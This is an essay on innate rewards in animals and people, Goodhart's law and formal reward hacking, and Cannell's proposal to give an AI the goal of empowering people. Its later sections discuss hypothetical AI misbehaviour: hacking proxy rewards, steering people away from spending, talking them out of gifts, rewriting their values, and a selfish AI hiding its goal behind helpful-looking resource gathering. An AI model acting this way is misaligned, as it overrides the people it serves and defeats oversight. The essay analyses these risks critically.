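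Infants know something about rank before they can talk. Lotte Thomsen and colleagues (2011) showed babies cartoons in which a large block and a small block got in each other's way. Babies of 10 to 13 months, but not eight-month-olds, looked longer when the large block gave way, which suggests that they had expected it to win. Olivier Mascaro and Gergely Csibra (2012) found that 15-month-olds expected the winner of one conflict to win the next against the same opponent. But a ten-month-old has spent her whole life among bigger people who get their way, so she could have learned that the bigger one wins. Both studies also measured what infants expect, which is different from wanting to win themselves.

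In experiments by Ashley Thomas and colleagues (2018), children of about two preferred a puppet that won because its rival gave way, but avoided one that won by knocking its rival aside. They evidently cared how a winner got its way, but these results don't show whether they wanted other people to defer to them.

Distant benefits seem less relevant to status than to play-fighting. A child whose playmates defer to her gets to use the swing right away. She could learn by trial and error that deference is pleasant, even if its largest benefits come decades later.

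People can care about approval even when it is useless to them. Byrnes points out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Lisa Zadro, Kipling Williams and Rick Richardson (2004) had people play a computer game of catch in which the other players stopped throwing them the ball. Being left out made people feel worse even when they knew that a computer controlled the other players. Exclusion by a computer can't affect anyone's prospects, but exclusion usually does matter, and people may have learned this without learning the exceptions. Byrnes accepts this possibility for arguments of this type.

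The best evidence for involuntary reactions comes from Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto (2008), who compared photographs of sighted and blind judo athletes at the 2004 Olympic and Paralympic Games. Winners from many countries threw back their heads, raised their arms and expanded their chests, and so did winners who had been blind from birth and could not have copied the pose. Losers who had been blind from birth slumped their shoulders. The electrodes mentioned earlier that caused sudden shame are perhaps the closest thing to the brain evidence Byrnes asked for, though they produced shame rather than pride. An innate display of pride makes an innate reward for status more plausible, but people could be born with ways of showing success and still have to learn what counts as success.

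### Respect, acceptance and money

Cameron Anderson, John Angus Hildreth and Laura Howland reviewed the human evidence in 2015 and concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental motive. They defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. They found that people with low status tend to have worse wellbeing and health, and that people watch their status closely and react strongly to threats to it. These findings held across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

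They also argued that status is more than a means of belonging. Leary and Gabriel (2022), in *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging*, trace much of the same behaviour to a wish for acceptance. On their account, people work hard, dress well, conform and gather resources that others need because they want others to value them. One way to separate the motives would be to offer people a choice between a group that would accept them warmly but give them low rank and a group that would give them high rank but keep its distance.

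Neither review settles whether the motive is innate. Anderson and colleagues call a motive "fundamental" if it has wide effects, exists everywhere and doesn't derive from the need to belong. Cannell's explanation also predicts a strong, universal desire, since children in every culture depend on people whose opinions matter.

Comparing status with money is more useful. Anderson and other colleagues reported in 2012 that people's happiness was more closely related to the respect they had in face-to-face groups, such as a university club or a class of business students, than to their income or social class. This would be surprising if people valued status for the options it gives them, because a large income usually buys more options than a club's admiration does. But respect might bring happiness through friendship, and cheerful people may find it easier to win respect.

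Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler (2004) found that people would give up some money for public recognition that brought no further payment. Keise Izuma and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains and found that hearing about their own good reputation activated part of the striatum that also responded to winning money. This doesn't show that the response to praise is innate, because Byrnes and Cannell both think people learn to value money, and the response to praise could be learned as well.

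### Winning and wanting to win

Researchers can measure rank in mice by putting two into opposite ends of a narrow tube and seeing which one backs out. In 2011, Fei Wang, Hailan Hu and colleagues found that dominant mice had stronger connections between neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex. Strengthening these connections made mice rise in rank, and weakening them made mice fall. In 2017, Tingting Zhou, Hu and colleagues recorded from this region during contests and found neurons that became active when a mouse pushed or held its ground. Activating the region with light made lower-ranking mice win immediately. Mice that had won enough times with this stimulation tended to keep their new rank without it, because input to the region from the thalamus had grown stronger. They also did better in contests over a warm spot in a cold cage.

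These experiments explain how a mouse perseveres and how winning makes later wins more likely. But a mouse could push harder because it wants to reach the other end of the tube, without caring about its rank. Experience also changes the circuit, which is partly in the cortex, and Byrnes believes the cortex learns from scratch. So although the circuit affects status, it is only weak evidence for an innate status reward.

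Annegret Falkner, Dayu Lin and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring a want. In their experiment, male mice learned to poke their noses into a port to get access to a weaker male, which they then attacked. Poking a port is not part of fighting, so the chance to fight must have been rewarding. But a mouse that enjoys attacking may not care whether the other mouse defers to it afterwards. Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt (2005) found that male macaques would give up some juice to look at the faces of high-ranking monkeys, but needed extra juice to look at low-ranking ones. Here the reward depended on the rank of other monkeys, which is useful to keep track of.

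To test whether an animal wants status for its own sake, researchers could let it work for signs of deference, such as another animal stepping aside, while keeping food, mates, safety and fighting the same. The animal would have to be too young to have learned what deference brings.

Byrnes no longer treats status as a single drive. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that prestige-seeking explains less of human behaviour than some people think. He now proposes a narrower innate reward, Approval Reward, which occurs when you think that a friend, or someone you admire, feels good while thinking about you. Status-seeking would then be largely learned, as a way of getting this reward.

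The narrower version is easier to reconcile with a genome that can't encode abstract ideas. Unlike empowerment, it also favours being liked over merely being able to affect people's moods. However, it is still speculative. In the comments on *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, no one has discovered the neurons he expects to mark someone as a friend or an enemy. His theory has also changed quickly. In June 2026 he added a notice to *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier account of admiration, advising people not to bother reading it.

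### Sex

Cannell and Byrnes agree about sex, since an animal that wanted only empowerment would never mate. The Australian redback spider is an extreme example of the conflict between empowerment and reproduction. During mating, the male somersaults onto the female's fangs, and she often eats him. Maydianne Andrade (1996) found that males mated for longer and fertilised more eggs when the female ate them. A dead male has no empowerment, but he would have had little chance of finding another female, so fertilising the extra eggs increases his fitness more than surviving would.

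Researchers have traced much of the path from a sexual cue to a reward in mice, but they have not done the same for status. Daniel Bayless, Nirao Shah and colleagues (2023) described a circuit that carries chemical signals about a possible mate to a group of neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. Activating these neurons made males mate, even when they had just mated to exhaustion. It also released dopamine, and males learned to activate the neurons themselves.

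A sex drive also needs a target, and the genome can't contain a picture of one. In 1998, Keith Kendrick and colleagues reported an experiment in which goats raised newborn lambs and sheep raised newborn kids. The males grew up to prefer mates of their foster mother's species, and still did after three years of living only with their own. Females switched back to preferring their own species within a year or two. This process, called sexual imprinting, resembles proxy matching, with maternal care marking the right examples to learn from. A general reward for having options probably wouldn't make a male's preference for the foster species last through years without contact with it.

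Sexual imprinting explains part of what animals find attractive, but the genome must supply the sex drive, the period for learning and probably some cues for telling the sexes apart. It is unclear how far the findings apply to people, who seem to learn not to be attracted to those they grew up with.

### Parental care

Parents give up food, sleep and safety to raise their young, and most of the benefit goes to the young. Mice of both sexes care for their pups, but virgin males usually attack any pups they find. Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues (2014) identified a group of neurons in the preoptic area, marked by the signalling molecule galanin, that become active during parenting. Destroying these neurons severely impaired care in both sexes. Activating them in virgin males stopped the attacks and made the males groom the pups.

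Grooming could be a reflex, like running from a looming disc, so Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues (2018) examined where the neurons send their signals. Activating the connections to the periaqueductal gray, the midbrain region also involved in play, increased grooming. Activating the connections to the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, made mice climb a barrier more often to reach pups but did not change how they treated the pups. The circuit thus has one branch for wanting to be near pups and another for grooming them.

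Ordinary mother rats will also work for pups. In 1969, William Wilsoncroft reported that mothers pressed a lever to receive one pup at a time, and kept pressing until they had collected hundreds. The strength of this desire depends on the state of the body, as does the weight on sweetness in the berry example. In experiments by Brandi Mattson, Joan Morrell and colleagues (2001), about a week after giving birth, most mother rats preferred a place they associated with pups to one they associated with cocaine, but later most preferred the cocaine place.

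These findings are from rodents, and nobody can do the same experiments on people. Byrnes makes the reasonable but unproven assumption that love and lust also have their own circuits in the human hypothalamus. Parental care is still much better evidence for a specific reward than status is, because it reduces the parent's options and researchers have found both the cells and the motivation.

### Is a family one agent?

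Cannell has described the exceptions to empowerment in two ways. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* lists sexual attraction together with empathy, love and altruism towards family and allies. In a comment replying to Byrnes, he called the exceptions "near exclusively related to sex" while discussing a future society that no longer reproduces biologically. If "sex" includes everything to do with reproduction, the second description covers parental care, but it still doesn't cover a man who gives his brother a kidney, so the first is more accurate.

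Cannell also suggested that these exceptions are less separate from empowerment than they look, because children usually share their parents' interests and can help them live longer. But this doesn't explain why parents care for their children. Hillard Kaplan (1994) measured the flow of food in three traditional societies in South America and found that it went mainly from older people to younger ones throughout life. Children ate far more than they produced, so parents would have had more food if they had kept it for themselves.

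His other suggestion was that love and altruism bind relatives and allies into "loose hierarchical agents", which also benefit from empowerment. A parent's sacrifice could then increase the family's total control over the future. Two problems arise if a brain tries to calculate this. First, care increases the total only if the calculation looks years ahead, to when the child can do things for itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent has 5 bits of control and a baby has 0.5, over separate things, so that the two figures add up. Caring for the baby tires the parent and reduces the parent's control to 4 bits, which leaves the family with 4.5. If the parent neglects the baby and it dies, the family has 5. Second, people go on caring for a dying child, even though looking further ahead would show no gain.

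The other problem is that families don't value their members equally, as a single agent would value its parts. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper's reproduction, B is the benefit to the relative's, and r is how closely they are related. Suppose a ground squirrel's alarm call costs her 0.1 future offspring and saves 0.3 for whoever hears it. If the listener is her full sister, r is 1/2, and the call is worth 0.15 to her, more than it costs. If the listener is a cousin, r is 1/8, the call is worth less than 0.04, and she should keep quiet. A single agent made up of both squirrels would gain 0.2 offspring in either case. Paul Sherman (1977) found that female Belding's ground squirrels were more likely to call when they had relatives nearby, and that predators were more likely to chase the callers.

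Hamilton's rule also predicts conflict between parents and offspring. Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a young mammal should want milk for longer than its mother should want to give it, because the mother is equally related to this offspring and her next one, while the offspring is more closely related to itself than to a sibling. Fights over weaning are common among mammals, and they would make no sense if mother and offspring were a single agent.

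To care for its kin, an animal has to know which individuals they are, and neither empowerment nor Hamilton's rule provides that information. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2007) looked for the cues that people use. Older siblings who had seen their mother caring for a new baby were more willing to help the younger sibling in adulthood, and more disgusted by the idea of sex with them. Younger siblings can't have seen this, and for them the number of years of living together in childhood predicted both reactions. The same cues therefore seem to guide both helping and sexual aversion.

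Living together can mislead people about who their relatives are. Many Israeli kibbutzim once raised unrelated children together in groups. Joseph Shepher (1971) examined nearly 2,800 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim and found hardly any between members of the same group. Later interviews suggested that attraction within the groups was more common than the marriages implied, so growing up together may cause less sexual aversion than Shepher thought.

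## How a cue comes apart from what it stands for

Growing up together is usually a reliable cue that children are siblings, but on the kibbutzim unrelated children grew up together. Any cue can fail in this way when circumstances change. A brain that estimated empowerment could also make mistakes, so a failure is informative only if we know which of three gaps caused it.

Greater empowerment does not always mean greater inclusive fitness. A male redback spider that calculated his empowerment perfectly would avoid the female's fangs, and would probably father fewer young as a result.

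An agent's estimate of its empowerment also differs from its actual empowerment. The agent may know too little, look only a few seconds ahead, or count useless differences, like the agent that preferred a hole with an echo. Learning makes the estimate somewhat more accurate. For example, a puppy that discovers it can push a door open will place more value on reaching the door.

The last gap is between either quantity and a specific cue. Learning doesn't narrow this one, because the cue's score doesn't depend on the world model.

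The test suggested for the dyed animal therefore applies to any failed cue. An animal that keeps responding despite plenty of evidence that the cue has failed is probably following the cue itself, while one that stops may be tracking something broader. But the test works only if the animal can discover the failure, which it cannot do in some of the best-known cases.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government relies on them to control the economy. People now use "Goodhart's law" for any case in which pursuing a measure makes it a worse guide to what it was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

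Two of the several mechanisms the law covers are especially relevant to animals. Selection can magnify ordinary errors, and a new environment can break the correlation between the cue and what it stands for.

Suppose an animal chooses a nest site from 100 candidates. The sites' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each site, the animal sees only a cue equal to the true value plus a random error with the same standard deviation, and it picks the site with the highest cue.

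The winning cue averages 3.55, but the winning site is worth only 1.77. Value and error vary equally, so on average half of a high score is quality and half is luck. If the animal could see the true values, it would get a site worth 2.51. Comparing more sites makes the overestimate larger:

| Sites compared | Cue of chosen site | Its true value | Value of the best site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
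| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The animal still benefits from being choosy, because the true value keeps rising, but this depends on how the errors are distributed. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa showed in 2023 that if huge errors are much more common than huge values, demanding ever higher scores eventually brings the expected value back down to the average, because nearly all very high scores are then due to error.

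Now suppose people build an artificial site with a cue of 6 and a true value of −3. The highest cue among the 100 natural sites exceeds 6 only about once in 900 tries, so the animal picks the artificial site about 99.9% of the time. It would do much better by choosing at random. A high cue did indicate a good site among the natural sites, but people made the new site in a different way. Unlucky errors in the cue have little to do with the animal's bad choice.

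The cue can remain a fairly good guide overall. Its correlation with true value is 0.71 among the natural sites and about 0.51 when the artificial site is included. But it fails at the very top of the ranking, where the animal chooses.

A second cue would help a great deal. Suppose the animal also smells each site, the smell has an independent error, and the animal picks the site with the best average of the two cues. From the natural sites alone, it would now get a value of 2.05. The artificial site looks excellent but smells bad, so the animal would choose it only about 1% of the time. A brain that combines many cues before choosing is therefore harder to fool than a brain with one, as long as the new object doesn't imitate several cues at once.

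### Mayflies on the road

Mayflies spend most of their lives in water as larvae and have to lay their eggs there. *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) studies swarms that laid eggs on a road beside a mountain creek near Budapest. Each female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all the eggs laid on the road die.

The cue is polarised light. Sunlight vibrates in every direction, but a smooth, dark, level surface reflects mainly the light that vibrates horizontally. For most of the mayflies' history, such a surface near a creek would nearly always have been water.

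The researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many insects landed on a patch ten centimetres square in half a minute. They changed the positions of the sheets at random. Adding up their 24 counts of one species on an evening in May 1997 gives these totals:

| Surface | Brightness | Polarisation | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
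| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

The black plastic and the black cloth were about equally dark, so darkness can't explain the difference. Shininess can't either, because the insects ignored the foil. On another evening, a slightly shiny black cloth with 15% polarisation attracted 38 landings while the plastic attracted 217, which suggests that attraction increases with the degree of polarisation.

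The swarm followed the plastic when the researchers moved it slowly, but ignored it when they held it upright, so that the reflected light no longer vibrated horizontally. Mayflies that they netted and released over another material flew back to the plastic. But after swarming ended for the night, mayflies settled on all the test surfaces about equally. The cue evidently matters only while the insect is in a reproductive state, much as sweetness matters more to a hungry animal.

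Dry asphalt polarised light by 31% and wet asphalt by 51%. The creek's ripples broke its reflection into patches whose polarisation varied in strength and direction, so by this one measure the road may look more like water to a mayfly than the creek does. But the choice tests compared artificial surfaces only with each other, so they don't show that mayflies prefer roads to water.

Mayflies can stray from water even when they start above it. Egri, Pereszlényi and colleagues (2017), in *How can Asphalt Roads Extend the Range of In Situ Polarized Light*, studied a species whose females swarm over a creek and then fly upstream before laying eggs. At a bridge, an asphalt road can divert them from the water. Science News' *Confused mayflies wreak havoc on a Pennsylvania bridge* describes a similar problem on a bridge where lamps shine on the road surface.

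Mayflies clearly follow the cue, but they have little chance to learn that it is misleading. Adults live for a day or two, and females die as they release their eggs, so they never find out what happens to their young. Their one hint is that the road is dry, and they lay eggs on it even after touching it repeatedly. Even so, the behaviour could be a chain of reflexes, with no reward involved.

### Evolutionary traps

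Bruce Robertson, Jennifer Rehage and Andrew Sih (2013) use the term "evolutionary trap" for cases in which rapid change leads animals to prefer food, mates or places to live that lower their fitness, even when better options are available.

A trap can form because something harmful acquires an attractive cue, as with asphalt, or because something attractive becomes harmful. Michael Singer and Camille Parmesan (2018) described a trap of the second kind among butterflies in a Nevada meadow. Cattle ranching had introduced a European plantain on which the caterpillars survived well, and over some decades the butterflies evolved to lay their eggs on it. When ranching stopped, tall grass shaded the plantain and made it too cool for the caterpillars. The butterflies kept laying on it, and the local population died out. Their preference had evolved recently and had been adaptive, so a trap doesn't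 require an ancient instinct.

A suspected trap is hard to confirm. Robertson and Richard Hutto argued in 2006 that researchers must show that animals like the bad habitat at least as much as a better one, and that they do worse there. The mayflies clearly do worse on the Hungarian road. Their behaviour makes it plausible that they like it at least as much as a better site, but the experiments didn't test this directly. In a 2016 review, Robin Hale and Stephen Swearer found that most work on habitat traps had compared only a few neighbouring sites, which provides little evidence on whether traps reduce whole populations.

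### Bottles and red rods

In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle species were trying to mate with beer bottles. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), the two biologists then put four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and six males climbed onto them in total. All six stayed until the biologists removed them. One male they found held on to a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

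National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences* explains that females of this species are larger than males and can't fly. A flying male therefore has to look for something big on the ground. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting from its small bumps attracted the males, since the bumps shine like a female's pitted surface. This is a reasonable guess from a brief field observation, but they did not vary the colour and the bumps separately.

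Ethologists call an artificial object a supernormal stimulus if it produces a stronger response than the natural one. The beer bottles that male jewel beetles try to mate with are a popular example, but Gwynne and Rentz did not give the males a choice between a bottle and a female. The males' persistence is also ambiguous, because a real female may take time to respond, so holding on could be a good general policy. Marking the males and checking whether they returned to bottles the next day would be more informative.

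An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot, and when a newly hatched chick pecks at it, the parent brings up food. Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck (1950) showed chicks a series of model heads and counted their pecks. The colour of the head made little difference, but the bill and its spot mattered. A thin red rod with three white bands received more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. If a chick's detector responds more strongly the longer, thinner, redder and higher in contrast an object is, and no real bill was ever as extreme as the rod, there would have been no selection for an upper limit on its response.

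The best-known part of the study concerns the colour of the spot. In the original counts, chicks pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Tinbergen thought they had grown tired of the red-spotted model because he had shown it to them much more often, so he corrected the figures. His later accounts left out the correction. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 without this imbalance and found that chicks do prefer red.

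Chicks also learn a more accurate cue. Jack Hailman found in the 1960s that newly hatched laughing gulls pecked readily at very simple models, but after about a week in the nest they pecked more at models that looked like their parents. Food helped to train them, in a process that resembles proxy matching. So even if a red rod fools a chick on its first day, that may not show much about what the chick will want a week later.

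### Sweeteners and contraception

Saccharin tastes sweet but provides no energy. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would learn to run to it and would keep running to it, so the sweetness itself must have been rewarding.

Yet mice can learn to tell sugar from an artificial sweetener. When Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues (2020) gave mice both, the mice drank similar amounts of each at first, but within two days they were drinking almost only sugar. By the test above, they seem to be tracking something broader than taste, such as energy.

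The mice may in fact be following a second cue. Tan and colleagues traced the preference to nerve cells that signal the brainstem when sugar reaches the gut. When they silenced this pathway, the preference didn't develop. Steven Zukerman, Karen Ackroff and Anthony Sclafani (2013) had already found that a sugar-like molecule the body can't use for energy also increased mice's appetite for a flavour. The gut apparently detects a type of molecule rather than the energy it supplies. So an animal that stops responding to a failed cue hasn't necessarily calculated the quantity the cue stood for.

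People who drink diet cola know that it contains almost no energy, and many choose it for that reason. Their world model is accurate and their behaviour is sensible, but the drink still tastes good. Knowledge can change what people do about sweetness without removing the reward.

Couples who use contraception know that it separates sex from reproduction, and they still want sex. Nothing in the brain seems to reward the expected number of descendants. If people wanted descendants for their own sake, men would pay sperm banks to accept their donations. Worldwide, the average number of children per woman has fallen from about five in the early 1960s to fewer than two and a half, partly because of contraception.

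Couples use contraception because they want sex for itself. Empowerment could explain why they want fewer children, since children limit their parents' options, but someone who valued only options could abstain, which is easier and more reliable. Cannell already accepts this exception. Contraception is therefore good evidence that a specific reward continues after its original benefit has gone, but it doesn't show how many other wants work the same way.

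### Do video games exploit a wish for control?

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell describes video games as "empowerment superstimuli" and thinks that most enjoyable genres exploit aspects of empowerment. In many games, pressing a button has an immediate and reliable effect, and new tools and places become available as the player progresses, far faster than in ordinary life.

There is some evidence that players like feeling in control. Richard Ryan, Scott Rigby and Andrew Przybylski (2006) found that people enjoyed games more when they felt competent and free to choose what to do. But feeling competent isn't the same as having many options. Ordinary planning could also explain the choices Brändle and colleagues found in Little Alchemy.

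People also enjoy pastimes that give them no control. Some play slot machines for hours although they can't influence the result, and large audiences watch strangers play video games online. Games also offer novelty, visible progress, a story and a chance to beat friends. An experimenter could test whether control is the main attraction by giving two groups equally difficult and varied games, one that always responds to players' commands and one that sometimes doesn't. If control matters most, the group with the less responsive game should lose interest sooner, even if both groups make the same progress.

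Cannell's phrase also creates a problem for the stronger version of his theory. A superstimulus scores high on a cue but lacks what the cue stands for. Adult players know that a magic sword gives them no power outside the game. If their brains calculated their real-life options using everything they knew, the sword should add almost nothing, and the lost sleep should count against playing. If games exploit a wish for control, the brain must be responding to something simpler, such as a quick and reliable connection between an action and its effect. That would be a heuristic reward for control, like the one Watson's explanation of babies' smiles implies.

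Cannell could reply that all useful computation is approximate, and that an estimate needn't be perfect to count as empowerment. In answer to Goodhart's law, he argues that instrumental convergence makes empowerment the most robust proxy available, and that agents are unlikely to use an approximation bad enough to break the convergence. Even if the convergence held as he states it, it would link empowerment to an agent's final goals without ensuring that a brain's quick estimate tracks empowerment. Selection would keep any estimate that worked well enough in the surroundings of past generations, which didn't include video games.

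### When is a proxy safe?

Skalse and colleagues asked under what conditions pursuing a proxy can never make things worse. They write J(π) for the total reward that an agent following policy π can expect, and they call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < J<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) but J<sub>true</sub>(π) > J<sub>true</sub>(π′).

Changing from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but is really a loss.

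Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. Rewarding it for only the attic makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the attic then ranks above cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two together are worth twice as much to her. Roughly, a proxy can safely leave things out only if their combined value is no greater than the value of any single thing it includes.

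That is already demanding, and allowing the agent to choose at random makes it much harder. Suppose three nest sites are worth 0, 1 and 3, and a cue scores them 0, 2 and 3. The cue puts the sites in the right order. But compare an animal that always takes the middle site with one that tosses a coin between the best and the worst:

| Policy | Average cue | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Always the middle site | 2 | 1 |
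| Coin toss between best and worst | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The cue favours the middle site, although the coin toss is better. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks every policy equally. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, such as those that never involve chance, there is always a safe proxy that differs from the true reward.

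Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The nest sites are an example. The original cue puts about one in four pairs of natural sites in the wrong order, so it counts as hackable, yet an animal that follows it gets a site worth 1.77 instead of an average one.

Skalse and colleagues describe a result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) about how large the loss can be when a proxy omits some of what matters. Suppose an animal divides its day between eating and watching for predators. Its welfare is the logarithm of the hours it spends eating plus the logarithm of the hours it spends watching, but its brain rewards only eating. Every extra hour of eating comes out of watching, and as watching approaches zero, the animal's welfare falls without limit. An innate reward function can therefore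 safely omit something if pursuing the rewarded things doesn't use it up.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes a less demanding standard. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, meaning the way the agent would otherwise behave. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is to choose a nest site at random, the original cue passes, because following it yields 1.77, compared with 0 for choosing at random. The cue fails once the artificial site is included, because an animal that follows it nearly always ends up with −3, even though cue and value are still positively correlated.

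*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this standard and proves that, under its assumptions, maximising a proxy corrected by its method will do no worse than the reference policy. Nobody corrects an animal's innate rewards during its life, but natural selection can change them over generations if individuals that respond less strongly to the cue leave more young.

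Whether selection would remove a failing cue depends on what would replace it. A mayfly that ignored polarised light and laid her eggs at random in the Hungarian woods would lose nearly all of them, because most of the ground is dry. Even beside a road, following the light may be better than having no cue. Selection would more probably favour mayflies that also used a second cue, such as whether the surface felt wet.

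## Giving an AI the goal of empowering people

The designers of an AI also have to choose a proxy, because nobody can write down everything that people value. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell proposes using people's empowerment as the proxy. He argues that an AI could be safe without a detailed model of anyone's values, as long as it gave people more power over their future.

Suppose a woman hasn't decided whether to become a doctor, open a restaurant or sail round the world. Health, money, skills and free time would help with all three, so an AI could start providing them without knowing which she will choose. Cannell's AI would use its world model to predict how different plans would turn out. It would find the woman in each predicted future, estimate her empowerment, and follow the plan with the highest estimate. A selfish AI could have the same design but look for itself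 in the predictions instead. Cannell thinks this may be nearly the only difference between a dangerous AI and a friendly one.

It would also make the two hard to tell apart. Cannell accepts that either AI would begin by gathering knowledge and resources for itself, since these are as useful for helping others as for helping itself, so people couldn't judge an AI's goal from what it said or did early on. He suggests examining its internal workings and testing it in closed simulations, where the difference might appear sooner.

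### What the argument assumes about people

The example of the undecided woman relies only on instrumental convergence. It would work just as well if her brain had no empowerment signal and she wanted to sail because some heuristic reward had made her love the sea. So the evidence about infants and animals doesn't count against this part of the proposal, and finding an empowerment signal in the brain would do little to support it.

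In Cannell's account of human motivation, fun, curiosity and status are all forms of empowerment. If this is right, an AI that cared only about people's options would care about most of what they care about. He uses this to answer the worry that such an AI would strip people of their humanity. He says it might eventually change or remove some human values, but clearly not the majority.

Byrnes objected that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves, so the AI's goals for them would differ from their own. The objection seems right even under the evolutionary reading that Cannell mostly accepts, since people would still want fun for its own sake.

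The convergence is also too weak to support the proposal, because the power theorems described earlier don't show that maximising options is the best plan for any particular person.

Byrnes also doubted that an AI would learn a usable concept of empowerment from everyday examples. He has such a concept himself but has no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Cannell replied that he would build empowerment into the AI as its objective rather than rely on the AI to learn the concept. The designers would then need a formula that works outside toy worlds, and Cannell agrees that the existing ones would need substantial modification.

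### Saving and spending

Charlie Steiner, commenting on Cannell's post, pointed out that an AI with the goal of making him powerful would oppose his using that power, because he might use it up. Suppose the woman has $1,000, and each dollar adds one distinguishable thing she could do. A $100 meal would lower her empowerment from 9.97 bits to 9.81, so the AI would advise her against buying that meal or the next one.

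Cannell accepts that a pure empowerment objective always favours saving over spending, but argues that much spending converts one kind of empowerment into another, as when someone pays for an evening with friends and gains allies. For other spending, he suggests matching the AI's discount rate to the person's, or using a learned model of what people want in the short term and empowerment only for the long term.

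The meal is a loss at every discount rate. Discounting makes next year's options count for less, but the meal doesn't give her more options at any time. A learned model of short-term wishes can help by giving the meal a value of its own. The designers would then have to decide how much pleasure is worth 0.15 bits, a question about her values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

They could also set a target date after which the AI is indifferent to what happens. It would build up her options until, say, 2050, and then let her use them as she liked. But it would still oppose every expensive meal before then, and in 2049 it might sell her pension to give her more cash on the target date. One commenter similarly objected that any cut-off could be too early, making the AI short-sighted, or too late, so that it never lets you spend your money.

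Some long-term aims also reduce people's options. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) give the example of a family that can travel less freely after having a child. They don't want assistants to prevent people from having children. A model of short-term wishes would not solve this problem, because parents want their children for decades. Cannell acknowledges that an AI serving a fixed group of people might try to end reproduction, and says this is less likely if it serves humanity in general. But an AI that counts future people's options may favour people having children whether or not they want to.

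The objection about giving up options therefore still stands. Cannell's additions reduce the problem only to the extent that they give the AI information about what people want to give up their options for.

### Changing the person

An AI could also change what people want so that they don't use up their power. Steiner feared that an AI would persuade or rewrite him into wanting power as an end in itself, and that it would do the same to someone who had started out as a sadist, leaving no trace of their original values. He compared this to many rivers running downhill into the same ocean.

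Byrnes asked how the formula could distinguish an AI that spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday from one that spends Monday brainwashing the person into becoming better at gathering them.

Cannell replied that a superhuman AI would do better to create wealth itself than to turn a person into a more effective earner. He added that it would have to preserve the person's identity, since otherwise it would be empowering somebody else. He also argued that it would have no incentive to alter anyone's long-term aims, because it would be working to help them achieve those aims, whatever they are.

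This last reply fails for aims that use up options. Suppose the woman plans to give half her savings to her brother. Under the same assumption about dollars, the gift would reduce her empowerment by 1 bit, and the AI could prevent that loss by talking her out of it. Empowerment is a maximum over everything she could do, so what she wants does not enter the formula directly. But her wants affect how much money she will have later, and the AI's predictions would include that.

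The identity requirement then has to provide most of the protection. Steiner noted that the AI would treat it as a limit and make every useful change within it. Cannell partly agreed, saying that without such protection the AI would push people towards the most long-termist version of themselves, and that it might have a reason to change their discount rates. Nobody has specified how much someone's wishes can change before she counts as a different person, so this objection is also unanswered.

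### A box that scrambles choices

Another commenter described an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts everything the person does, and the output determines the fate of the universe. The person's actions carry a great deal of information about the future, but the person has no idea which action leads to which outcome.

A small example shows the problem. A panel has ten on-off switches, and each of its 1,024 settings produces a different future. If every setting is labelled, the person using the panel has 10 bits of empowerment and can choose the future she wants. If a cipher scrambles the settings, she still has 10 bits, because each setting still leads to a different future. But unless she can break the cipher, her chance of getting the future she wants is 1 in 1,024.

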